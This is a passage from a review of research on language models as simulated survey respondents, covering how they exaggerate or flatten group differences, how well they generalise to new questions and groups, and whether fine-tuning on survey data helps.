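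Real models do not always choose the most common answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* offers a direct test, because each model answered the same questions in both ways. The table shows how much larger the share of variation due to group membership was in the models' answers than in human answers, in percentage points, for the median combination of question and attribute.

| Model | General Social Survey, one answer | General Social Survey, stated percentages | World Values Survey, one answer | World Values Survey, stated percentages |
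|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | unusable |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 3.1 | 13.6 | 5.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Asking for percentages instead of single answers more than halved the excess for Llama 3.3 70B on the World Values Survey, but slightly increased it for both Claude models on the General Social Survey. Single answers can therefore make exaggeration worse, but they are not its only cause.

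The flattening that Wang and colleagues found may be partly due to their method. They used the probability each model assigned to each answer option, and earlier comparisons of read-out methods showed that these probabilities often concentrate on one or two options. When the models were given eight earlier answers but no profile, their overall results had a total variation distance of 22 to 51 points from the survey. Adding the profile reduced the median model's distance by less than 1 point. If a model puts most of its probability on the same wrong option for nearly everyone, all groups will look similar. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might enlarge the small differences they found.

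### Attitudes, circumstances and political labels

Wang and colleagues also divided the Pew questions into those about people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, and those about attitudes, such as what the government should do about inequality. They describe this analysis as exploratory. The table shows how many of the real differences each method reproduced.

| Type of difference | Median language model | Logistic regression |
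|---|---|---|
| All differences in circumstances (474) | 76% | 92% |
| All differences in attitudes (807) | 22% | 77% |
| Differences in circumstances of 20 points or more | 92% | 99% |
| Differences in attitudes of 20 points or more | 34% | 94% |

The contrast between circumstances and attitudes is strongest for religion. The median model kept 63% of the size of the differences in circumstances between religious groups, but none of the difference in attitudes.

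This explains which differences survived in that experiment, but it can't resolve the wider dispute. *When Synthetic Users Fail* used mostly attitude questions and found that models exaggerated group differences. Ratto found that models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience, which are closer to circumstances than to attitudes. This may be because some circumstances are easier to infer from a profile than others. A high income makes owning shares likely, but a person's race or education is a much weaker sign of whether they could get a doctor's appointment.

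Topic is a better-supported explanation. Ratto tested the same three models on all seven topics and found that they understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. The models also rarely reproduced which groups differ most.

Much of the evidence for exaggeration concerns political labels. Shor and colleagues used all 30 answers to place each respondent on one political scale, and the simulated parties were too far apart on it in 26 of 27 models. The bank-confidence example also concerns political views, as do the exaggerated party feelings that Bisbee and colleagues found with ChatGPT 3.5. Much of the evidence for flattening concerns religion, ethnic origin and race.

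Shor and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that the models relied heavily on a respondent's party, but found much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately. A model that overweights party and underweights everything else would exaggerate differences between parties and understate differences between other groups, such as religious groups. This pattern has exceptions. Janssen and Anderies found compression on climate change, a contested political topic, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* found exaggerated differences between countries.

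### Model size and the amount of profile information

Larger models tend to show larger group differences. In each of the five model families that Wang and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the real differences in the Pew data. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, the smallest model exaggerated least. Shor and colleagues found that the median small model overstated the distance between the parties by 120 percent, versus about 260 percent for large and cloud-hosted models. A larger model may therefore reduce flattening on one question but increase exaggeration on another.

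The problem that Wang and colleagues found persists in larger models. They also tested three commercial models on the Pew data, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. The best models, commercial or not, reproduced about 60 percent of the real differences, compared with 82 percent for the logistic regression. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question, so an audit of one model is weak evidence about another.

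Adding the profile brought Llama 3.1 8B's group differences 1.9 points closer to the real ones on average, but 104 more of them ran in the opposite direction from the real ones. A better average score therefore doesn't guarantee that a simulation gets the direction of group differences right.

The amount of information in the profile explains little of the dispute. Pew gave its models demographic profiles and earlier answers, as did Wang and colleagues, but the two found errors in opposite directions. When Wang and colleagues cut the profile from 15 attributes to ten, the share of differences between groups that the median model reproduced fell only from 41.8 to 40.0 percent. The share was also about 40 percent with the full profile and none of the eight earlier answers, but 22.6 percent with the earlier answers and no profile. The important factor was whether the prompt named the attribute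 that defined the groups. Dropping an attribute lowered the share by 7.6 to 14.0 percentage points for comparisons between the groups it defined, and by at most 2.5 points for other comparisons.

Wang and colleagues then kept each respondent's own earlier answers in the prompt but added the profile of another person, chosen at random. The median model reproduced 36 percent of the real differences between groups when they grouped the Pew predictions by the profile in the prompt, but only 12 percent when they grouped the same predictions by the respondents' true attributes. On one question, real respondents with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. The simulated gap between these income groups was 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt's profile and 2 points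 when grouped by the respondents' true income.

This experiment suggests that exaggeration and flattening can have the same source. A simulated group difference mostly reflects what the model associates with a label, and that association can be too strong for party, too weak for race and in the wrong direction for religion. Reducing every simulated difference by a fixed factor would therefore bring the parties closer to their real positions but make religious and ethnic groups look even more alike.

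## What does it mean for a simulated respondent to generalise?

A simulated respondent generalises if it accurately predicts answers for questions or groups whose human answers the model did not receive. This matters to practitioners because simulation is useful mainly where answers are missing. For example, a town council that wants to know what young renters think of a new library may have only related data to put in the prompt, such as the same renters' views on other matters or other residents' views on the library.

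Simmons and Savinov tested whether such conditioning data help, and distinguished two ways a model could generalise. A model generalises across response variables if a group's real answers to some questions improve its predictions of that group's answers to other questions. It generalises across demographics if real answers from some groups improve its predictions for other groups.

Suppose the council has asked all residents about parks, buses and local taxes, but not about the library. To predict their views on the library, it needs a model that generalises across questions. If it did ask about the library but reached no young renters, it needs a model that generalises across groups. For a new question and a group it has never reached, it needs a model that does both.

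These abilities draw on different information. Predicting renters' views on the library from their views on taxes requires information about which opinions go together among renters. Predicting renters' library views from those of homeowners requires information about how renters differ from homeowners. A model could have either kind of information without the other, so success across questions is weak evidence of success across groups.

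### How the experiment worked

Simmons and Savinov used the 2016 and 2020 waves of the ANES. After dropping incomplete records, they sorted the remaining 4,397 respondents into cells by age, race, gender, education, income and party. The task was to predict 11 "feeling thermometer" ratings from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the same scale Bisbee and colleagues used. Respondents rated the Democratic and Republican parties, liberals, conservatives, Christians, Jews, Muslims, and Black, white, Hispanic and Asian Americans.

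The model was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, from 2023. The prompt told it to answer as a single person, using only the political knowledge that person would have. It then gave the person's six attributes, listed the 11 groups and asked the model to complete a table of ratings.

To test generalisation across questions, Simmons and Savinov filled in the start of the table with the cell's real ratings. With two known ratings, for example, the table might begin with 30 for Muslims and 72 for Jews, and the model had to supply the other nine. The number of known ratings ranged from 0 to 10.

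To test generalisation across groups, they placed 0, 2, 4 or 6 worked examples before the request. Each example described a different cell and gave all 11 of its real ratings. The final request could also include known ratings for the target cell. Machine-learning researchers use the term in-context learning when a model picks up a pattern from the prompt while its parameters stay the same.

Simmons and Savinov scored only the ratings that the model had to fill in. If $E_d$ is the mean absolute error on those ratings for a cell $d$, the error for a broader group $g$, such as all Democrats, is the average over the set $D_g$ of cells that belong to it:

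$$E_g = \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{d \in D_g} E_d$$

### Who benefited from the data

On average, the error fell as the model received more known ratings or more examples from other groups. By this standard, it generalised from both kinds of data.

The results by race were much less even. As the number of known ratings grew, the error fell for non-Hispanic white respondents but rose for non-Hispanic Black respondents. Examples from other groups also mainly helped white respondents. For some demographic groups, the extra data made almost no difference.

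The rise for Black respondents is surprising because the known ratings were their own, so correct information about the group made predictions about it worse. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that the model applied links between ratings that hold better among white Americans. For instance, if it inferred from a warm rating of the Democratic Party that a person feels cool toward Christians, it might predict well for white Democrats but badly for Black Democrats.

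Some of the change may also come from how error is measured. Known ratings are left out of the error calculation, so the error with ten known ratings is based on a different set of ratings than the error with two. If the remaining ratings are harder to predict for one group, that group's error can rise even though the added data did no harm. Scoring the same questions with and without the data gives a cleaner comparison.

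### The gain from conditioning

That comparison gives a simple quantity, the gain from conditioning. For a group $g$, it is the error without the data minus the error with it:

$$\text{gain}_g = E_g^{\text{without}} - E_g^{\text{with}}$$

The gain is positive if the data helped and negative if they did harm. The average gain over a population weights each group by its size, so a large group's improvement can outweigh a small group's loss. In the following invented example, the errors are in thermometer points.

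| Group | Share of population | Error without data | Error with data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| B | 25% | 14 | 12 | +2 |
| C | 15% | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 12.2 | 9.45 | +2.75 |

The data reduce the average error by more than a fifth, but they increase the error for group C by half. That group's predictions go from the most accurate to the least accurate. If every group counted equally, the average error would still fall by about 0.7 points. A user who cares about group C would do better to leave the data out.

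Wang and colleagues use the same subtraction to measure what a demographic profile adds to a prompt. To account for chance, they resample the respondents 10,000 times, score both versions of the prompt on the same resampled people each time, and count a gain or loss only if the 95 percent interval excludes zero. Otherwise they call the effect unresolved. Without such a check, an apparent gain or loss in a small group may only reflect who happened to take the survey.

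Gains and losses can also cancel when researchers add only a description of the respondent. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compared prompts with and without demographic details on the World Values Survey, and found that overall agreement with human answers can look stable while the details shift errors from some groups to others. Gains and losses cancelled across models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), where a demographic profile improved the predictions of five instruction-tuned models, left two unchanged and made five worse, so the average effect was close to zero.

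### Did the majority's examples cause the gap?

Simmons and Savinov offer an explanation for why examples helped some groups more than others. They drew the examples at random, and most ANES respondents are white, so most examples described white people. If an example helps more when it resembles the target, white respondents would gain the most, and each additional example would widen their advantage. Simmons and Savinov did not test this, but called for research on how to select examples. A direct test would keep the number of examples fixed and vary how many come from each group.

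Their explanation, based on the make-up of the ANES sample, does not show why the known ratings increased the error for Black respondents, because those ratings came from the target cell itself.

No later study appears to have run the direct test on survey answers. The closest experiment is slightly older and concerns text classification. In *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023) had language models infer occupations from biographies, classify the sentiment of tweets, and judge whether posts were offensive. They compared several ways of choosing ten examples for the prompt, and measured fairness by the largest gap between demographic groups in how often the model recognised a true case.

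Examples from the target's own group did worst of all the selection methods, on both accuracy and fairness, which is evidence against the idea that demographic resemblance makes examples useful. A balanced set of examples did better, and examples with similar wording to the target text did best on average. Randomly chosen examples improved accuracy in about 70 percent of cases but reduced fairness in about 60 percent.

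This is only weak evidence against Simmons and Savinov. A dentist's biography describes a dentist whether its subject is a man or a woman, so an example from the same group adds little information about the right answer. In a survey, the model has to predict the group's opinions, so an example from a similar group could be far more informative.

Aguirre and colleagues also show how hard a gain can be to interpret. One small model, Alpaca-7B, scored 2.3 out of 100 on the biographies without examples and 82.1 with them. The model probably learned from the ten examples how to give its answer in a usable form, not what a dentist is. Part of an average gain on a survey could have the same source, and that part would be little evidence that the model can carry opinions from one group to another.

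The answers in the examples also affect what the model chooses. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) varied the examples for a question about how people travelled in a US household travel survey. When every example contained the same option, the model chose that option 82.4 percent of the time. When no example contained it, the share fell to 57.8 percent. With random examples, it was 80.0 percent.

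This suggests that examples from the majority could harm predictions for a minority in a different way, by pulling every prediction toward the majority's answers. That would make predictions more accurate for people who agree with the majority and less accurate for people who don't. Resemblance between respondents would then matter only because similar people tend to give similar answers. An experiment could separate the two explanations by using examples from white respondents whose ratings match those of Black respondents.

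*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) still selects past respondents at random. For each General Social Survey question, it draws 20 and shows the same 20 to the model for every person simulated. In a sample that mirrors the US population, most of the 20 would be white, regardless of whom the model is simulating.

### How far does the result reach?

The experiment used only one model, now several generations old, and later work suggests that the choice of model matters. Meister and colleagues started with a prompt that named a group, then added the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. This improved the predictions of every model they tested except GPT-3.5, the family that Simmons and Savinov used. It also reduced a stereotype that overstated Democrats' willingness to read books. Across 235 book summaries, simulated Democrats were "very unlikely"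 to read a book 13 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for real Democrats, and adding the real answers made this gap much smaller.

Another early model lost accuracy overall. In *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), a model based on Alpaca-7B matched a group's preferences less closely when it was given real examples of them. The harm that Simmons and Savinov found for Black respondents may therefore be partly a weakness of older or smaller models. But Meister and colleagues' result is an average over groups, so it does not rule out a loss for one of them.

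The 11 ratings are also closely related. A cell whose members feel warmly toward the Democratic Party will usually feel warmly toward liberals, so predicting one rating from the other is much easier than predicting views on a library from views on immigration. Wang and colleagues set a harder task with the Pew data by excluding questions from the same family as the target. With eight earlier answers added to a full profile, the median model reproduced only about 1 percentage point more of the real group differences. The distance between questions may not fully explain this small increase, because the increase was similarly small in the ISSP data, from 33.5 to 34.9 percent, where they excluded only one closely paired question.

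A test on individuals in Taiwan had a somewhat better result. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave three models each person's demographics and answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey, and had the models predict the same person's answers to 14 others. Each of the 14 was related to at least one of the 28. The table shows how often each method predicted the exact answer.

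| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% |
| Weakest language model | 47.6% |
| Best language model | 52.1% |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% |

The random forest, a conventional machine-learning method, had an advantage because it learned from about 960 other respondents who had answered the target questions. But the language models had some help too, because Ku and colleagues put the population's overall distribution of answers to those questions in the prompt. The models had to work out only how each person differed from it. The 5-point lead over the demographic regression suggests that the 28 answers were useful, but it doesn't measure the gain from conditioning, because it compares two different methods.

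Simmons and Savinov also scored averages, which can match even when the distributions of answers do not. They prompted for one person's ratings but compared them with the average of a whole cell. Their prompt also placed everyone in 2019, although the surveys date from 2016 and 2020.

The size of the cells is also unclear. The main text gives 220 cells, or about 20 people per cell on average, but the appendix gives 570, which would mean fewer than 8. Averages over so few people are noisy, so even a perfect model would have some measured error. The noise probably affects small groups more, but it would not by itself make their error rise as the model receives more data.

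*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* provides the most direct evidence against a general disadvantage for small groups. In its experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote personas from people's answers to between 20 and 80 percent of the questions in the General Social Survey, then used them to predict how demographic groups answered the remaining questions. Predictions improved as the share of known questions grew. When the model also received people's true demographics, personas based on at least 40 percent of the questions predicted better than a prompt naming a single attribute. With 80 percent, their total variation distances were lower in all three random splits of the questions, at 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the single-attribute prompt.

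The advantage was largest for the smallest groups, whereas Simmons and Savinov's results for race would suggest the opposite. The personas drew on far more than ten ratings and covered many topics, so they may have given the model a better picture of people it would otherwise stereotype. Fine-tuning may also spread the benefit more evenly, since *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) found similar relative improvements across groups, including some absent from the training data.

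The two experiments do not directly contradict each other. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* defined each group by a single attribute and averaged the results over all small groups, including religious, regional and racial ones. Results for Black respondents could therefore have worsened even though the average improved.

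## How well do simulated respondents answer new questions?

A prompted language model tends to do well on a new question when the answers follow closely from people's party, circumstances or earlier answers. Its performance also depends on how new the question is. The table lists several ways a question can be new, ordered roughly by distance from what is already known. In the table, the town council from the library example is assumed to have residents' answers about parks, buses and local taxes.

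| How the question is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Another item in the same set | Bus fares, when residents have already rated the bus routes |
| A new topic | The library |
| A later survey wave | The library, two years after the other questions |
| Written after the model's training data ended | A library closure that the council announced last month |
| A different kind of task | Whether to buy a yearly library card for $40 |

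A question can be new in more than one of these ways. No study appears to have tested all five on the same people, so comparing results across the five ways also means comparing different models, countries and scores.

### Nearby questions and new topics

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested questions close to the known ones. They built digital twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years, and held out 183 questions from the same panel. They scored each answer by dividing the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the answer scale, then subtracting the result from 1. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The best of their three open-weight models had an average accuracy of 78.8 percent.

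They also measured, for each question, how well the twins reproduced which people gave higher answers than others. The best average correlation was 0.59, compared with roughly 0.2 for other twins in the 19 preregistered studies described below. Some of this difference probably comes from the subject matter, because the German panel asks about employment, family and household equipment, which people's other answers often reveal.

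Simulated respondents are less accurate on new topics. Verasight had GPT-5.2 simulate 2,000 respondents on 52 questions about health care, society, education, technology, life and politics. The simulated share for each answer option was off by 14.5 percentage points on average, with larger errors on the non-political questions.

### A later survey wave

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, split the records of LISS, a Dutch household panel, at 2023. LISS repeats some questionnaires with the same people and runs others only once. In one test, the models received a person's background and answers to one-off surveys from before 2023, then predicted that person's answers to the repeated questionnaires in 2023. A second test used answers to the repeated questionnaires to predict answers to one-off surveys from 2023 and 2024.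 Each test covered 500 people and three models.

The table shows GPT-5.4's results on the first test. An exact match means the model chose the same option as the person. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and real shares for each question, which is 0 when the shares are identical.

| Information about the person | Exact matches | Distance from real shares |
|---|---|---|
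| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background variables | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus earlier answers with the most similar wording | 52.9% | 0.315 |
| The same, plus earlier answers with the most similar meaning | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The model matched almost half the answers without any information about the person. Background variables added 2.9 points, and earlier answers added at most another 2.4. The simulated shares improved much more, but part of this improvement may be an artefact. In the version without personal information, the model received the same prompt 500 times, so its answers could vary only by chance.

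The strongest predictor of a correct answer was how much people's answers to the question varied. The models did best when most people agreed and worst for people with unusual patterns of answers. By topic, the simulated shares were closest to the real ones for family, politics and religion, and furthest from them for social integration, leisure and personality. The models also failed to reproduce which people resemble each other. Jia and colleagues sorted the real and simulated respondents into clusters with similar answers, and the two sets of clusters had an agreement score of at most 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

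A later survey is a limited test of how well simulated respondents answer new questions. Many answers, such as a person's religion or number of children, barely change from year to year. The models are also newer than the surveys, so their training data may include published findings from 2023.

### Questions about recent events

Verasight's June 2026 test included questions about events that happened after the model's training. The firm drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records. It then used statistical models based on about 15,000 of its own survey respondents to assign each citizen a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their finances and a main news source. GPT-5.4 estimated how likely each simulated person was to choose each option on 16 political questions. Verasight weighted the results to match the population and compared them with human answers that the model had not been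 given.

The average error was 6.6 points per answer option. This measure makes questions with many options look easier, because it divides the same total error among more options. The last column of the table therefore gives the error as total variation distance.

| Question | Options | Average error per option (points) | Would have to change answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
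| Donald Trump's approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Military operations against Iran | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13% |
| Higher taxes on corporations and high incomes | 6 | 6.1 | 18% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Voting for a third-party candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| Federal budget choices | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
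| Awareness of the US strikes on Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

On the first two questions, the simulation's error was close to the noise floor, which Verasight estimated by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from its survey data. Pollsters ask both questions constantly, and party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95 percent of the variation in the answers. The test therefore can't show whether GPT-5.4 did well because it had learned from thousands of published polls or because partisanship makes these answers easy to predict.

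The question with the largest error was about the January 2026 strikes in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training data ended. But recency can't explain the whole pattern, because the error on statehood for Washington, D.C., an old issue, was almost twice as large as the error on military operations against Iran. The Venezuela question also asks how much people have heard about the strikes, which depends less on their politics than their opinion of the strikes would.

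Verasight's prompt may have caused some of the errors. The firm listed DC statehood, budget tradeoffs, third-party reform and deportation policy as topics that many Americans have never considered, and told the model that "don't know" should often be the most probable answer for people who pay little attention to politics. Questions on these four topics had the largest errors after the Venezuela question.

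Adding current news to the prompt to supply missing information made most results worse. The simulated people converged on the national picture in the news summary, so they differed less from one another. It worked better to have the model estimate the national result directly, then shift the simulated answers halfway toward that estimate. This helped most on difficult questions about recent events, but the result is then partly a national forecast, which contains no information about how groups differ.

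In Pew's experiment, Smith and colleagues examined "timely and topical" questions separately. They concluded that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, but that conclusion also covers other questions, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost on timely ones. Elections offer a clearer test because a model cannot have learned results that did not yet exist. Verasight found that simulated polls had larger errors than ordinary polling averages in the 2026 Senate races.

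### Experiments, choices and prices

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether survey answers can predict behaviour in a different kind of task. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, which took each person almost two and a half hours in total. Each participant's simulated twin received their answers about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The twins then predicted the answers to 88 held-out questions from 17 tasks, of which 16 were experiments on judgement and decision-making and one was a study of whether people would buy 40 products at stated prices. In the last wave, participants answered the held-out questions again, which showed how consistent their answers were.

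The twins' accuracy was 71.7 percent, which is 88 percent of the 81.7 percent that people scored when repeating their own answers. But random guessing scored 59.2 percent, so the twins' improvement over guessing was only about 56 percent as large as people's.

The twins often gave the textbook answer when people did not. In one experiment, participants could take a vaccine with a 5 percent risk of death to prevent a flu with a 10 percent risk. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 percent of twins did. In another, participants estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and 98.8 percent of the twins gave the exact number.

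In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They varied how much information they gave GPT-4.1 about each person. The accuracy score works as it did in the German study, and the correlation is again across people for each outcome.

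| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Most of the accuracy came from what the model predicts about people in general. All the personal information added 1.4 points to accuracy, and the difference between the full twins and those with only demographics was too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation improved more than accuracy did, so the extra answers helped the model predict who would score higher than whom. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' average answers were 0.35 standard deviations from the human averages. They calculated that a survey of about ten people would have a similar error.

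Predictions of purchase decisions are still much less accurate than people are consistent in repeating them. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used the pricing task from Twin-2K-500 to test 30 people on 20 products. Given a person's full survey transcript, GPT-5.4 nano correctly predicted 57.3 percent of the purchase decisions in one wave and 55.8 percent in the other. A coin toss would get 50 percent right, and people repeated their own decisions 85 percent of the time.

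Accuracy rose to 62.3 and 62.6 percent when Deng and colleagues replaced the transcript with evidence from seven relevant questions, about restraint in spending and taste for distinctive brands, plus rules for when each should affect a purchase. They developed the rules from the decisions of 20 other people about 20 other products, so the test involved new people and products but the same task.

The same researchers found a smaller gain in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026). They rewrote 100 people's transcripts as profiles of each person's background, way of making decisions, and preferences. This raised accuracy on the held-out questions by 1.3 points for one model and 1.2 for another. Most of the gain came from the pricing questions and from the part of the profile that describes preferences.

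### When a held-out question is not really new

A held-out question is one whose human answers the researcher kept out of the prompt, but the results may still be in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues found signs of this with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known published experiment but did not reproduce the effect in a newly designed one. The 16 experiments in Twin-2K-500 are all based on published research, so its accuracy figure may partly reflect what the model had already learned about them.

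The best check uses human answers that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended. The model must also have no web search, or it could find results published since. If only older questions are available, a researcher can ask the model for the national result without any persona. If that estimate is close, an accurate total from simulated respondents is weak evidence that their individual answers are accurate, though it doesn't prove that the model memorised a poll. Researchers can also compare published questions with unpublished ones if party and other attributes predict the answers to both equally well. Verasight's test doesn't meet this condition, because its most frequently polled questions were also its most partisan.

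A held-out question can also nearly repeat one that the model was given. If the prompt contains a resident's view of bus fares, the model can predict their view of bus ticket prices by doing little more than copying. The Dutch study has a mild form of this problem. Its simulations did well on family and household questions, but the background variables already included details such as household composition. The German study may have the same problem, since its supplied and held-out questions came from the same panel.

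One check is to remove every supplied question that closely resembles the target and see how much accuracy falls. Wang and colleagues did part of this by excluding questions from the same family in the Pew data. Another check is to compare the language model with a simple statistical model given the same known answers. For the library question, the council could fit a regression on half of the residents, using their answers about parks, buses and taxes to predict their library answers, and then compare the two models on the other half.

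If both the regression and the language model are accurate, the known answers were probably enough to predict the new one, and the language model's score is little evidence of a wider ability. If only the regression is accurate, the known answers contained useful information that the language model failed to use. This happened in the Taiwanese election survey, where a random forest outperformed every language model. If only the language model is accurate, it must have used something outside the known answers. That could be general knowledge about people or a memorised result, so the check for published results is essential.

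The regression shows how well the known answers could predict answers to a new question, but it can't replace the language model on a question nobody has answered. A simple baseline that works for such questions is to copy each person's answer to the most similar known question. A language model that can't beat this baseline has shown little ability to generalise across questions.

### Do some groups lose more accuracy than others?

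Nobody appears to have measured whether prompted models lose more accuracy on new questions for some groups than for others. This would require the error for each group on both familiar and new questions:

$$\text{loss}_g = E_g^{\text{new}} - E_g^{\text{familiar}}$$

Each group's error on new questions needs to be compared with its error on familiar ones, because the new-question error alone doesn't show how much accuracy was lost. Suppose the error for group A rises from 4 points on familiar questions to 10 on new ones, while the error for group B rises from 12 to 13. The simulation is still less accurate for group B, but its error grows by 6 points for group A and only 1 point for group B. A user who had checked the simulation only on familiar questions would greatly underestimate its error on new questions for group A.

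Existing studies don't fully show whether accuracy gaps between subgroups differ between original and new questions. Peng and colleagues found that in the new studies, digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They did not compare these gaps with those on the original Twin-2K-500 questions, but other researchers could, because both datasets are public and contain the same people.

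Jia and colleagues found similar accuracy across gender, age and household stage when predicting later answers. That is reassuring for those three attributes, but the largest gaps in US studies are by party, race and education. Even in the Dutch panel, predictions were least accurate for people with unusual patterns of answers. Comparing accuracy by age or gender can miss this problem if those people are spread across all the groups.

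Verasight's simulation had average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. It made opinion within each party too evenly divided, the opposite of the exaggeration that Shor and colleagues found. But these averages cover all 16 questions, from presidential approval to the strikes on Venezuela, so they don't show which party's error grew most on the newer questions. Pew found that twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults, but that finding also combines timely questions with the rest.

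## Does training on survey data carry over to new questions and new groups?

Training a language model on survey results usually improves its predictions for questions and groups not in the training data. In the largest US test, the improvement was nearly as large for new groups as for groups in the training data. Much of the improvement seems to come from learning how people in general answer surveys, and it can disappear on a survey unlike those in the training data.

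### How a model learns a whole distribution

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the percentage of each group that chose each answer. Training only on each group's most common answer would leave out the people who disagree. Each training example pairs a question and a group, such as people who live in the South, with that group's percentages. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to bring its probabilities for the option letters closer to those percentages.

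The measure of mismatch is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p_H(a \mid q,g)$ is the share of group $g$ that gave answer $a$ to question $q$, and $p_\theta(a \mid q,g)$ is the probability from a model with parameters $\theta$, the loss for that pair is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{a} p_H(a \mid q,g)\,\log\frac{p_H(a \mid q,g)}{p_\theta(a \mid q,g)}$$

Training minimises the average loss over all pairs. Each answer's term in the loss is weighted by the share of real people who gave that answer, so the loss is large when the model gives a common answer almost no probability. If 30 percent of young renters oppose a new library and the model predicts 1 percent, the loss is 0.78. If 1 percent oppose it and the model predicts 30 percent, the loss is only 0.31, although the total variation distance is 0.29 in both cases.

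Training on full answer distributions helped much more than training on the most common answers. On new questions, the average Wasserstein distance for Meta's Llama-2-7B was 0.173 before training, 0.163 after training on the most common answers and 0.106 after training on the full distributions.

### New topics and another institution's survey

Suh and colleagues' dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,362 questions and about 70,000 question-group pairs. The training part has 3,229 questions from 53 Pew surveys, with answers from 22 groups, each defined by one attribute. The other 133 questions come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and are used only for testing. A second test used OpinionQA, an existing set of about 500 contentious questions from 14 other Pew surveys.

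The table shows the Wasserstein distances for Llama-3-70B, the largest model trained. The human floor is the distance that randomly resampling the real respondents would produce.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Human floor | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Share of removable error removed | 41% | 50% |

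Only the error above the human floor can be removed. On OpinionQA, that was 0.107, and training removed 0.044 of it, or 41 percent. The trained model's error was still about three times the floor on both tests.

Training also narrowed the gap in accuracy between the parties. On the General Social Survey questions, Llama-3-70B's distance fell from 0.187 to 0.093 for Republicans and from 0.128 to 0.076 for Democrats. Suh and colleagues gave every group the same number of training examples, which may explain why every group improved.

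The gains varied by topic. On the OpinionQA survey about guns, which were not the main topic of any training survey, the distances for the three smaller models fell by only 24 to 30 percent. On the survey about trust in science, they fell by 54 to 67 percent, and the training data included surveys on scientists and COVID-19. Some of the benefit doesn't depend on topic. When *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained a model on Pew questions about one topic at a time, its predictions improved on almost every other topic.

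Training on any topic can teach a model to spread its probabilities over several options. Suh and colleagues also trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which put so much probability on single letters that its distance on OpinionQA was 0.308, far worse than giving every option an equal share. After training, the distance was 0.109, almost the same as the base model's 0.106. A large improvement over letter probabilities can therefore come mostly from fixing a problem with this way of reading the model's answers. Users who already ask a capable model to state percentages would probably gain less from training.

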